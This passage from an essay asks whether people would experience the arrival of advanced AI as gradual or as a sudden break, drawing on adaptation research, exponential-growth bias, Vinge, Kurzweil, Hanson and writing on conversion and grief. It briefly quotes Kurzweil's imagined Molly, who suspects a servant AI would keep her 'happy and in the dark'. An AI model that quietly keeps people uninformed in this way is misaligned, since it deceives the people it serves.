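Patel and Sutskever agreed that the economic effects lagged far behind what one would expect from the models' test scores. This supports Sutskever, because the effects that might disturb people had mostly not reached them. But Patel could still be right that people will also adapt to those effects when they come. To judge that, we need evidence about people who have lived with a change for years.

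### How fast unusual weather stops being news

The climate is a useful test because it changes gradually and researchers have good records of it. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied 2.18 billion Twitter posts by 12.8 million people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They used the number of posts containing weather words to measure how remarkable people found the temperature.

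The researchers used each county's average temperature for each week of the year, from 1981 to 1990, as a reference. Some counties had since warmed in a given week of the year and others had cooled, so the researchers could compare places where an unusual temperature was new with places where the same temperature had become common. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud cover and the number of Twitter users, and looked at each county's temperatures over the previous 15 years.

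People posted more about the weather when a cold week was colder than the reference or a hot, humid week was hotter. But once cold weeks had been 3 °C colder than the reference for more than five years in a row, people no longer remarked on them. Remarks about unusual heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. From the data on cold weeks, Moore and colleagues inferred that people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier, with the most recent of those years counting most.

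They then measured mood by using software to score the positive and negative words in posts that didn't mention the weather. Unusually cold or hot weeks made people's posts more negative, and the researchers found no sign that this effect weakened, even after five to ten years. People had stopped talking about the temperatures but still seemed to dislike them as much as before. Moore and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the false story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it dies.

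They also applied the shifting baseline to 40 simulations of the twenty-first century in which greenhouse gas emissions stay high. The country becomes much hotter than it was in 1981–2010 but only slightly hotter than what people would by then consider normal, and in 26 percent of years the weather would seem cooler than normal.

The study is limited because it does not follow the same individuals for 15 years and because people who post on Twitter are not typical of everyone. A person may also stop posting about warm winters while still remembering that winters used to be colder. But the difference between the two measures matters for Gradualism, because "people get used to it" can mean either that they stop remarking on a change or that it stops hurting them. Altman's claim that wonders become routine requires only that people stop remarking on them. His claim that people can adapt to almost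 anything also suggests that changes stop hurting them, and in this study people stopped remarking on the change while it still hurt them.

### Losses that people do not get over

Hedonic adaptation is psychologists' term for a person's return to their usual level of happiness after a good or bad event. In the classic study, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 people who had won large lottery prizes, 22 similar people who had not, and 29 people paralyzed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group at 3.82, and the accident victims at 2.96. The difference between the winners and the comparison group was small enough to be due to chance, and the winners took less pleasure than the comparison group in everyday activities such as talking with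 a friend.

The victims in this study were happier than one might have guessed but clearly less happy than the comparison group, so it did not show that everyone adapts to everything, as many people remember. The study was also small and questioned each person only once, so it could not show how anyone's happiness had changed.

In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), Richard Lucas and colleagues used a 15-year survey that followed more than 24,000 people in Germany. Those who lost their jobs became much less satisfied with their lives and then partly recovered. On average, they did not return to their earlier level even after finding work again. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly to losing a job as people who had not.

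For disability, the recovery was smaller still. Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, followed 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain, for about seven years before they became disabled and seven years after. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, with the larger falls among the severely disabled, and showed little recovery. (A fall of one standard deviation would take a person from the middle of the population to about the sixteenth percentile.)

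### How far these results carry over to technology

The unemployment study is the most relevant to Altman's essay, because he expects whole classes of jobs to disappear. He could answer that people in a much richer society would not suffer in the same way, especially if nobody thought less of them for being out of work. That may be true, but we can't tell from the German survey, because it covers people who lost jobs while most of those around them kept theirs. The survey does show that people can get used to using a technology much faster than they recover from what it does to their lives.

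The results for weather may not apply directly to technology. People experience the third week of January only once a year, so five years of adjustment amounts to about five experiences. Many people use a phone dozens of times a day. If adaptation depends more on repetition than on time, a new device could come to seem ordinary within days. Weather also fluctuates, which hides the trend. And people choose many of their devices, as they can't with weather, and designers work hard to make them easy to get used to.

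Technology, however, can change much faster than the climate. Moore and colleagues stress that their result has large consequences because people's expectations adjust quickly compared with the pace of warming. Suppose someone's idea of normal is always four years out of date. If her county warms by 0.05 °C a year, the present is only 0.2 °C warmer than what she considers normal, even after 3 °C of total warming. A technology whose power doubles every twenty years will always be about 15 percent more powerful than what she considers normal, while one that doubles every year will always be 16 times as powerful.

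Even a constant factor of 16 need not feel like a break. She might get used to being out of date, with no particular day marking a sudden change. But if the doubling time shrinks to six months, the factor rises to 256. And if Altman is right that AI could fit a decade of research into a year, being four years out of date would mean missing what used to be forty years of progress. Quick adaptation therefore supports Gradualism less well when progress accelerates, as Altman expects, than when it is steady.

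Moore and colleagues also warn that people may be less likely to get used to sudden events such as storms and floods, and that temperatures beyond those in their data might cross physical thresholds. Both cautions apply to technology. A program's small monthly improvements resemble gradual warming, but being replaced by that program at work is a sudden event, more like a flood.

### Mowshowitz's criticism, and Altman's interest in reassurance

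Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI for a living, went through Altman's essay almost line by line in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He agreed that people get used to weird things remarkably quickly, but he disputed Altman's claim that "most of us are pretty used to" AI. He thought this was clearly false of people in the world or the United States as a whole, and probably false even of Altman's readers. Even he had not found time to learn everything the latest models could do.

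In his view, people had mostly found ways to ignore AI. They were busy, so they took the easiest benefits for granted and told themselves they were used to it so they could get on with their day. He thought the world still looked fairly normal because people had not got used to the new capabilities. If they had, there would already have been far more AI-assisted fraud and disinformation, and far larger productivity gains. If he is right, further adaptation would make the world stranger.

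Mowshowitz also objected that Altman's standard for "not wildly different" is too easy to meet. People probably loved their families and swam in lakes in 10,000 BCE. By that standard, neither farming nor the industrial revolution made life wildly different, so Altman's statement is weak evidence that the coming change will be gentle.

He read much of the essay as a message not to worry and not to regulate OpenAI. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* interprets the essay as a well-timed answer to polls that showed public skepticism and to warnings of mass unemployment from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complains that many of Altman's statements sound more like "pitches" than attempts to think about the future. Altman does have a clear interest in a calm public, because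 his company needs customers, investors and lenient regulators, and by July 2026 it was preparing to sell shares on the stock market.

This is a reason to give less weight to his reports of how people feel about AI, but it doesn't affect the evidence on adaptation, which other people collected for other purposes. He has also warned about superintelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), on November 30, 2026 he called for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, because people may be unable to control systems vastly beyond their understanding. He admitted that this was not a natural position for him. It is also in tension with the last line of his 2025 essay, where he hoped that humanity would scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence".

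Mowshowitz's most serious objection is that people can't adapt to everything. Some changes kill people, and others take away what they need to survive or compete. Altman relies on history. Earlier tools made people more capable, but Mowshowitz expects superintelligent machines to do nearly everything better than people can. He compares this to chess, where for a short time after computers overtook human players, a human and a computer together could still beat a computer alone. Then the human stopped adding anything. If other work goes the same way, people would have nothing left to manage, so he sees no reason to expect the experience to be "impressive but manageable", as Altman predicts.

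## The view that superhuman intelligence would be felt as a break

Vinge argues that people would feel a break because superhuman minds would change the world too quickly for them to get used to it. Kurzweil reaches a similar conclusion from a smooth curve of technological progress, but he adds that only some people would see a break.

### Vinge's argument from speed

Vinge compares how fast different processes can try things out. Natural selection can test a new body or behavior only by letting animals live with it, which takes generations. People can imagine the results of an action and drop bad ideas without trying them, which he thinks lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. A machine that ran such simulations much faster than a brain would bring another speed-up of the same kind. It could also set off Good's intelligence explosion, in which each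 generation of minds arrives sooner after the last. Vinge concluded that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come in the next century.

Vinge describes two ways a mind could be superhuman. A weakly superhuman mind would think as a person does, only faster. At a million times human speed, it would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. A strongly superhuman mind would also think better. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach even one human insight after a thousand years of experience. He thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to what would follow the Singularity.

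He expected the start to surprise even the researchers responsible, and imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been catatonic and that they were only adjusting some parameters. If computers were in everything by then, it might seem as if human artifacts as a whole "had suddenly wakened". His only comparison for what would happen a month or two later, or a day or two, was the rise of humankind.

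In 1998 Vinge clarified who would see this as sudden, explaining that the speed-up would have "the appearance of 'Verticality' over the human phase" (quoted in Hanson's mailing-list post *Singularity*, 1998). The change would look vertical compared with the pace of human history, just as human history looks vertical on a chart of the history of life. The people who invented farming did not experience a sudden break, but the animals they hunted and displaced could not adapt in time.

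Vinge's comparison therefore supports the view that people who stay at the old speed would feel a break, but it is little help in predicting what people who speed up would feel. He more or less accepted this in posts exchanged with Finney and colleagues. He agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the Singularity as a horizon, and he allowed that "augmented participants might take it in stride". He still preferred "singularity", partly because he doubted that someone would be the same person afterward. He thought the change from a four-cell embryo to a child was too large for "horizon" to describe, even though you could call the child an enhanced version of the embryo.

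### Kurzweil's smooth curve and abrupt break

The growth curves in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* have no mathematical break. But he thinks that before the middle of this century growth rates will be so high that the changes "will appear to rupture the fabric of human history", at least to people who have not enhanced their brains.

He asks what 1,000 scientists could do if each were 1,000 times more intelligent than scientists today and thought 1,000 times faster. A calendar year would feel like a millennium to them, and they would spend part of it making themselves smarter and faster still. Once they were a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, they would make a century of progress, at today's rate, in an hour. An unenhanced person would find the world transformed after an hour's lunch, while the scientists, who had thought through every step, might remember the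 work as long and fairly gradual.

Kurzweil had already made this point in his 2002 conversation with More. He said that growth might look infinite to someone who could not follow it, but that the changes at any given time would be comprehensible to someone, even if only to a superintelligence (More and Kurzweil). He knew of equations, worked out with the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which growth does become infinite, but he did not base his forecast on them. His view is compatible with a limited version of Kelly's. People who merge with the technology might find the transition ordinary, while those who stay as they are find it shocking.

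However, Kurzweil also expects superhuman minds to seem like "devoted servants" to unenhanced people, meeting all of those people's needs with a trivial part of their own power. In an imagined conversation in the book, a woman from 2004 named Molly asks how she will keep up with the Singularity, and a machine from 2048 tells her that she will need just one virtual assistant. She suspects that it would keep her happy and in the dark. The machine denies it, but her suspicion is reasonable. If the servants were good enough, she might barely feel the change, just as an airline passenger barely feels the plane's speed.

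### Why exponential growth surprises people

Part of Kurzweil's case does not depend on superhuman minds. He thinks people have an "intuitive linear" view of the future. They assume that the present rate of progress will continue, even if they have watched it rise, because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. He believes the rate doubles about every ten years. By his estimate, progress over the whole twentieth century equaled about 20 years at the year-2000 rate, and progress over the twenty-first will equal about 20,000 years at that rate.

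One of his examples is a man who owns a lake and wants to protect his fish from lily pads that double every few days. For months he sees only tiny patches. When the pads cover less than 1 percent of the water, he decides it is safe to take his family on vacation. He comes back a few weeks later, after seven doublings have multiplied the pads by 128, and finds the whole lake covered and the fish dead.

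Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate such growth exponential growth bias, the subject of *Intuition and exponential growth*. In the classic experiment, published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be in the tenth year. The index grew about 2.7-fold each year, so the exponential answer is about 22,000. Ninety percent of people answered with less than half of that.

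According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, people in these experiments extended the series by a constant factor, but one that was far too low. With typical values from that model, they multiplied by at most about 1.2 each year instead of 2.7. Someone who does this from 148 would predict about 400 for the tenth year, which the real series reaches in the sixth.

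Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, treats the 1975 experiment as flawed research that scientists cited more and more during the Covid pandemic. One reason for caution is that nobody can tell from five numbers how long a trend will last. Most things that grow exponentially eventually slow down, and a person who gave a low answer may have expected pollution to do the same.

More recent experiments avoid some of this difficulty. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, the researchers described an imaginary disease that would infect about a million people in 30 days. When they gave its growth rate, 90 percent of people guessed too low, and the median guess was 15,000. When they gave its doubling time, 67 percent guessed too low, and the median was 256,000. They asked other people how long the disease would take to reach a million cases,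 and the median answer was exactly right. So people may be much better at judging when exponential growth will reach a given level than at judging how high it will be on a given date.

How well people predict growth also depends on how the data are presented. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. They extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves when the points were noisy, and they did better with a logarithmic scale. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, with 122 participants, found the largest errors on ordinary scales and at a late stage of an epidemic, when errors do the most harm. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found much less underestimation when they gave people a falling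 series instead of a rising one, but even then only about a quarter of people met the statistical standard.

These results show that people forecast badly, but someone can forecast badly without feeling a break. Suppose something doubles every year, and a woman always expects it to grow next year by as much as it grew this year. If it has just risen from 50 to 100, she expects 150 and gets 200. The year after, she expects 300 and gets 400. Each time the result is a third higher than she expected, so no year surprises her more than another. But if she forecasts ten years ahead when it is at 100 and doesn't look again until then, she expects 600 and finds 102,400.

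The bias therefore mainly shocks people who look away, as the lake owner did, or who commit to a forecast years ahead. It is less likely to shock someone who checks every week and can change her plans. A student who begins ten years of medical training has committed to such a forecast, so she may be shocked even if she follows the news closely.

The bias may also affect how people see the past. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes a March 2020 study in which people estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average estimates rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and people underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent. If people misjudge other kinds of growth in the same way, a transition could surprise them when it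 comes and still seem fairly steady when they look back.

Kurzweil's exponential view has sometimes been a better guide than expert intuition. In 1990, he writes, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome doubted that anyone could finish it in 15 years. With one doubling a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes a little over 13 years, and the project announced its completion in 2003. But people can also overcorrect. Kurzweil gives the example of investors in the Internet bubble of the late 1990s, who expected faster growth than even an exponential would justify. He made a similar mistake in 2003, after James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil said it would take five to ten years, but no such drug was on sale ten years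 later.

### More's surge and Chislenko's horizon

More took a position between Vinge's and the Gradualists'. He expected a "surge", in which progress keeps accelerating and transforms human life rapidly but not discontinuously. In the conversation with Kurzweil, he called this change "historically, if not subjectively, extremely fast". A fifty-year transition would fill a person's whole working life but only about one four-thousandth of the roughly 200,000 years our species has existed.

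More also thought that people could be at different stages at the same time, and that each might become posthuman in steps. He thought it fairly likely, for example, that people would greatly extend their lives before becoming superintelligent. If so, there may be no date that everyone remembers as the break. One family might remember the year the grandmother stopped aging, and another the year the father lost his profession. More preferred this picture partly because he feared that a sudden Singularity would attract people who wanted salvation.

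Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the exchange Hanson organized, thought "Singularity" was the wrong word. He proposed "Concept Horizon" because a horizon depends on where the observer stands and moves when she does. He argued that nobody has an adequate model of modern civilization and that most people have never tried to form one. He asked how long we must wait before we call the system unpredictable. He wrote that for most people the Singularity point had already arrived. The future would look about as confusing to them as the present, and would only change faster or slower.

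If Chislenko is right, civilization passed beyond most people's understanding long ago, so they cannot feel a future break when it does. But people can feel a break without understanding its cause, as depositors do in a bank run. A nurse who knows nothing about computer chips would feel one if she lost both her job and the value of her training.

Michael Lorrey, who took part in the mailing-list discussion, concluded that nobody would ever reach the Singularity. As people's intelligence grew, he argued, they would see further ahead and would always consider themselves human and whatever lay beyond them superhuman. Lorrey's argument resembles Kelly's claim that the Singularity always seems near, but it depends on people becoming more intelligent along with their machines. Lorrey thought that anyone too many software generations behind would become obsolete, in work and in culture. For such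 a person, the Singularity would not keep receding, and he would see other people pass into it.

### What might slow the change down

The most direct objection to Vinge is that fast thinking does not make everything else fast. In 1998 More argued that even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, its effects on the world would be continuous. A superfast mind would still have to wait for experimental results, and it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies.

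Suppose that a new drug takes ten years, five for thought and five for trials in patients. A mind that thought infinitely fast would still need five years for the trials, so it would transform medicine, but not suddenly. Vinge would have to answer that simulations can replace most of the trials, since simulation is what gave human thought its advantage over natural selection. But they can do so only where people or machines already know enough to simulate accurately. Proofs and computer programs need few physical experiments, so mathematicians and programmers could feel a break years before farmers do.

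Institutions may adapt more slowly than experiments proceed. Max More pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains became evident in the mid-1990s, because companies first had to reorganize their work. Kurzweil replied that people were adopting each new technology faster than the last. Vinge thought it plausible that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and not depend much on the people who stayed behind.

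The delays More describes may even make a break more likely. He expected habits, emotions and company politics to hold progress back until very close to the Singularity, when people would understand them well enough to change them. Kurzweil's models might therefore overstate early progress and understate progress in the last stages, "as practice catches up to technology". If capabilities build up for years while institutions ignore them, and the institutions then change all at once, people could experience a much sharper change than the technical curve shows.

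Hanson's main objection was that easy improvements run out. He described an engineer who makes herself 1 percent smarter, then uses her greater intelligence to do it again. If the first improvement takes a year and each later one is equally difficult, each takes about 1 percent less time than the one before, and infinitely many fit into 101 years. But if each improvement is 2 percent harder than the last, each takes about 1 percent longer, and there is no explosion. The outcome depends on whether intelligence or difficulty rises faster, and Hanson thought that difficulty usually keeps up. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so the return to further education eventually falls. For decades computers had made chip designers more capable, but chips had kept improving at the same rate because the design problems had become harder.

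Hanson also doubted that faster processors would speed up economic growth, because the growth rate had risen enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains stayed the same speed, and had hardly changed over the past century while processors became vastly faster. Hal Finney, another participant, replied that computers might have no great effect until they passed a threshold of power, which they might not have reached yet. Hanson answered that even if computing came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its existing rate, the economy would double about every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

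The historical record can't settle this, because so far people have done the research and computers have only helped, while Vinge's claim is about machines that do the research themselves. But Hanson was right that Vinge needed to argue for his timing. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman minds might transform the world over a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of their arrival. Vinge's answer was mostly the analogy with evolution. In September 1998 he still considered a very hard takeoff the likeliest outcome. The next likeliest, he thought, was no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage very complex software.

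He did suggest a way to tell whether the Singularity was coming. If programmers kept building large systems by deterministic engineering, he would bet against it. If the most powerful systems came to work in unpredictable, more biological ways, it was probably coming. The large neural networks of the 2020s, which developers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule, are much closer to the biological kind. This is some evidence for superhuman machines, though not necessarily for a sudden change.

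The last objection is to the claim that the new minds would be beyond human understanding. Vinge had compared people facing superhumans to goldfish facing people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, but people can, so they could learn a good deal about minds more capable than their own. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He had also come to think that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no smarter than a person, but receive extraordinarily good intuitions from processes below its awareness.

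If Hanson is right, people might foresee more of the change and prepare for it, but partial understanding may not be enough. Finney observed that even a butterfly has a useful model of human beings, because it treats them as large animals and flies away, which is often the right thing to do. This model will not help the butterfly, though, if people decide to pave the meadow.

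## The objection that gradual accounts leave out moments of emotional and spiritual significance

Gradualists and their opponents both tend to ask how surprised people will be. The significance objection is that surprise is only part of the experience. Technology can advance smoothly while particular moments change what people hope for, mourn or hold sacred. An account of living through the change is incomplete if it leaves out those moments, even if it describes the pace of change accurately.

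*Culture in the Code* (2026), a paper that applies anthropology to AI, discusses "griefbots", commercial programs that imitate a dead person's voice and personality using the digital traces that person left behind. Suppose that these programs improve by the same small amount every month, and most people who try each new version find it slightly better than the last. One month, a widower plays a sentence and for a second believes that his wife has spoken. A chart of the program's quality would show no jump that month. He may go on talking to the program for years, and the paper warns that such grief may never resolve. A Gradualist could correctly write that voice imitation slowly improved and that people got used to it, but this account would leave out the moment when the widower believed he heard his wife.

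Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, comes closest to making the objection in detail, though not against Kelly or Altman. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticizes scenarios by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which people gradually lose influence as AI erodes or takes over their institutions. He thinks these scenarios treat people as onlookers. How people react to a technology depends on what they think it means for them, and their reactions affect what happens next. When a company lays off staff, for example, whom the public blames may matter more than the true cause. He adds that many people already feel AI intruding on "sacred human territory".

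Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for a break in society that people bring about because they expect the technological singularity. It could happen while the machines are still improving smoothly. This adds to the objection the causal claim that people can slow a technology down by striking against it or banning it. But he focuses mostly on conflict between groups, relies on historical analogies, and says little about what an individual mourns or worships. That part of the argument has to come from writers on religion, literature and choice, most of whom were not thinking about computers.

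### Sudden conversions after slow preparation

The American psychologist William James based *The Varieties of Religious Experience* on lectures he gave in Edinburgh in 1901 and 1902. *Lecture IX* defines conversion as a process, "gradual or sudden", by which a divided and unhappy self becomes unified and happy through a firmer hold on religious realities. He thought each person has a central group of ideas to which they are most devoted and from which they act. In a conversion, religious ideas move from the edge of the mind to this center. This turning point in meaning can happen even when nothing in the outside world has changed.

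One of his cases, which he took from Tolstoy, goes from faith to unbelief. On a hunting trip at the age of twenty-six, a man called S. prayed at bedtime, as he always had. His brother, who was watching, asked whether he still kept that up. They said nothing more about it, but S. never prayed again. Tolstoy compared the remark to a finger pushing a wall that was already about to fall, because it made S. realize that he had lost his faith some time before.

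James thought sudden changes in a person often build up gradually. New information can weaken a system of beliefs while habit holds it in place, until a shock, or an occasion that exposes the weakness, makes it collapse all at once. He also quotes the psychologist Edwin Starbuck on athletes who train for years until one day the game seems to play itself through them. James attributed such changes to "subconsciously maturing processes", whose results people notice suddenly.

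So Kelly could be right that a transition builds up smoothly and unnoticed, and people could still feel a break on the day they realize what has already happened. Something trivial may prompt that realization. Suppose a translator has become less and less confident over three years that her work needs a human mind. An offhand question from her daughter could end what confidence she had left, and a historian looking for a technical advance that week to explain the change would find none.

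James also thought suddenness depends partly on the person. In the next lecture of *The Varieties of Religious Experience*, he writes that someone whose mind has no such hidden activity can convert only gradually, much as people grow into new habits. If he is right, two people could live through the same years of technical progress and give different but accurate reports of whether it felt sudden.

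He also reports a survey of a hundred evangelical church members, in which 93 percent of the women and 77 percent of the men said they had backslid in some way since their conversion. Starbuck found that only 6 percent had given up the faith that the conversion confirmed, while most of the others had only lost some of their ardor. The survey exaggerates how well conversions last, since people who lost their faith entirely had probably left the church and so were not surveyed. But it shows that strong feelings can fade while the change that came with them remains. Altman's remark that wonders become routine is about the feelings. A student who gives up on becoming an illustrator after seeing what a program can draw may stop being amazed within weeks and still never go back to illustration.

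### Ordinary time and marked time

The historian of religion Mircea Eliade argued in *The Sacred and the Profane* (1957) that time is not uniform for religious people. They see ordinary days as passing for good, but believe each festival returns them to the same sacred time. He called any appearance of the sacred in the ordinary world a "hierophany". He thought even nonreligious people keep traces of this outlook, since the town where they were born or first fell in love stays special to them. A chart of technological progress gives every year the same width, so it doesn't show such differences in significance.

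In *How ‚Secular‘ and ‚Modern‘ are our Technological Practices and Culture?*, Mark Coeckelbergh applies the word to digital technology. He writes that people know machines are supposed to be tools, but they give robots names and shout at computers. Someone who searches the internet relies on a system she does not control, and may be grateful when what she needs appears, much as hunter-gatherers felt that an animal had given itself to the hunter. He adds that technology makes such experiences possible but does not guarantee them, and that no artifact has a fixed meaning.

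People also create special moments on purpose. The anthropologist Arnold van Gennep divided rites of passage into separation from an old life, an in-between or "liminal" stage, and entry into a new life. In January 2026, Dario Amodei applied the idea to AI, writing that humanity was entering "a rite of passage", in an essay that a reader posted under Kelly's. A rite often gives a gradual change a date, which is partly arbitrary but has real effects. Nobody becomes an adult overnight, but after a coming-of-age ceremony relatives may treat a boy differently, and he may think of himself differently.

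In *The Sense of an Ending* (1967), the literary critic Frank Kermode uses a clock's ticking to make a similar point. The clock repeats the same sound, but people hear "tick-tock". They treat the tick as a beginning and the tock as an end, and the time between them seems to have a shape that the time from tock to the next tick lacks. Kermode uses the Greek word *chronos* for time that merely passes and *kairos* for a moment that gets its significance from its relation to an end. He thought people need beginnings and ends to make sense of history because they live and die in the middle of it.

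Kermode's example of the ticking clock supports the objection, since people hear a structure in the ticking that a record of the sound would not contain. But they hear the "tock" as an ending whether or not anything has ended. Kermode also observed that a prophecy of the end of the world can fail without losing its appeal, because believers calculate a new date. Kelly could say the same of forecasts of the Singularity.

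### Changes in what a person can know and value

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise and also change what she cares about. Tasting a durian for the first time does the first, and having a first child often does both. According to standard decision theory, a person should weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Paul argues that she cannot do this when deciding whether to have a transformative experience, if she wants to choose based on what her life would be like. She can't know beforehand what the outcome would be like for her, and her values may change as a result of it.

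Her best-known example is a chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have become vampires all say that it is wonderful and that a human can't understand it. They may be telling the truth, but they now judge by a vampire's standards. The same difficulty affects Vinge's suggestion that augmented people might take the Singularity in stride. If they later report that it was gradual and pleasant, their reports will be good evidence of how it felt to them, but not of whether an unaugmented person should want it.

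Paul's argument also raises a problem for studies of life satisfaction. A man may rate his life at 7 out of 10 the year before his daughter is born and at 7 again three years later, when he would give his life for her. On that scale he has fully adapted, because it measures how satisfied he is but not what his satisfaction is about.

None of this shows that transformations are sudden. Some parents come to love a child over months. People mostly take up new technology in small steps, each of which they can imagine well enough beforehand. A woman might let a program draft her letters, then advise her on her marriage, then choose her friends. After fifty such steps she could have values she would once have rejected, though she never faced a choice that seemed transformative. A Gradualist could accept all of this. Such a gradual change is more worrying than a single dramatic choice, because nothing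 would prompt her to stop and think.

### Grief over what people thought they were

In his May 2026 lecture, Clark discussed a graph that combines AI systems' scores on more than forty tests. He told his audience that they saw "a bunch of lines going up", while he felt vertigo. He then described the same years through events in his own life, which the graph does not show. In the summer of 2023 he used AI to catch typing errors. By January 2024 he was using it to understand how having children had changed his marriage, and in August 2025 it persuaded him to go back to therapy.

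Benjamin Bratton, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, thinks a whole culture shares the loss. In *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, he takes up Freud's idea that Copernicus, Darwin and psychoanalysis each removed humans from a privileged place they had assumed was theirs. Bratton calls such discoveries Copernican Traumas and thinks AI is becoming another, because it shows that intelligence is not unique to humans. He sorts Western reactions to AI using the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's stages of grief. People in denial say AI is only autocomplete, and angry people defend a human spark against AI. Those who bargain hope laws and ethics boards will control it, depressed people expect catastrophe, and people who accept it take comfort in thinking it was inevitable.

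He doesn't mean the stages as a diagnosis, and they come in no fixed order. People can be in two at once, like critics who say in one sentence that AI isn't real and must be stopped. But he thinks the grief responds to something real, the "slow and then sudden" breakup of beliefs a culture relied on, which resembles Tolstoy's leaning wall. He also observes that anger may have less to do with what AI does than with what it means. If so, people could react strongly to a small technical step and barely react to a large one.

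The scheme's weakness is that it can treat any opinion as a symptom of grief. Bratton would classify a legislator's belief that safety laws will work as bargaining, but whether the laws will work is a separate question. He also ends by saying that he does not feel grief himself. He admires the scientist James Lovelock, who knew he was dying when he wrote his last book and calmly expected machines to succeed humans as the main form of intelligence on Earth. So someone can believe that AI has changed what it means to be human and be content about it.

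Mark Pesce, a writer and virtual-reality expert, is a Gradualist who describes the grief more directly. In *Peri-Singular* (2026), he recalls a dinner with Vinge in about 1999 at which Vinge roared, "You're a GRADUALIST!" Pesce accepted the label. He pointed to mass extinctions that look instantaneous in the rock record but took tens of thousands of years or more, and he saw no reason why the Singularity should be different for people living through it. He still holds this view, but he now describes a gradient that ends in being "utterly overwhelmed", and he finds himself further along it every day.

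Pesce writes that programmers are in mourning because machines now outperform them at the tasks they based their self-worth on. He expects lawyers, financial advisors and eventually everyone else to follow. He calls this the Great Decentering, the time when people lose their claim to be the most intelligent beings on Earth. His evidence for the programmers' grief comes mainly from online reports discussed by the writer John Allsopp, and untroubled programmers have less reason to post.

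His position is consistent, however. He believes the curve is smooth, with no single day on which everything changes, but also that people's understanding of themselves is changing permanently. The Decentering lasts for "days, months and years", so a turning point in meaning does not have to be a moment. People who know only that machines are improving steadily can't tell whether they are living through such a turning point.

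### How yes-or-no markers change the look of a trend

Experiments on climate graphs show that a discrete marker can affect people's judgment. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2025) showed one group a graph of winter temperatures in a lakeside town over several decades, and another group a graph of whether the lake had frozen each winter. Both graphs reflected the same warming. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw temperatures rated the impact of climate change on the town at about 6.6 on average, and people who saw the lake data rated it at about 7.5.

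Across the main experiments, with 799 participants, yes-or-no data raised the perceived impact by 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), a modest effect. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who saw the yes-or-no data would give the higher rating about 61 percent of the time. A computational model and follow-up experiments with another 398 people suggested that the effect arose because people tended to see a sudden shift in the yes-or-no data, although the warming had been gradual. Liu and colleagues call this an illusion.

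The result supports both the objection and the gradual account. The lake graph shows less about temperature than a temperature chart does, because a winter that barely fails to freeze the lake looks the same as a very warm one. But it shows more about life in the town, where children either skated that winter or didn't. The last winter on the ice ends a tradition, which a temperature chart doesn't show. Still, a person who concludes that the climate changed abruptly that year is mistaken.

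A writer can present AI progress in the same way. Clark followed his graph with a list of firsts, from passing the bar exam in March 2023 to gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Even if every item is true, such a list will probably make progress look more sudden than the graph does. The experiments are also limited here because the participants were judging a town on a page and had not lost a lake themselves.

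People naturally divide experience into events. In a method the psychologist Darren Newtson introduced in the 1970s, participants watch a film of someone doing an everyday activity and press a button whenever one meaningful unit ends and another begins. They tend to agree on where the boundaries are. In *Event Perception* (2007), Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues proposed that viewers constantly predict what will happen next. On this account, when their predictions start to fail, they form a new idea of what is going on and experience that as a boundary.

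These boundaries affect memory. Youssef Ezzyat and Lila Davachi (2014), in *Similarity Breeds Proximity*, found that people remembered two items as further apart in time when a boundary lay between them, even though the intervals were equal. If memory works this way over years, a person whose expectations failed in 2023 might feel that 2021 was much longer ago than it was. Someone who had expected steady progress, and got it, would feel this less. But this extrapolates from experiments that last minutes, and over years people have time to revise their expectations gradually.

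### Hindsight and disagreement

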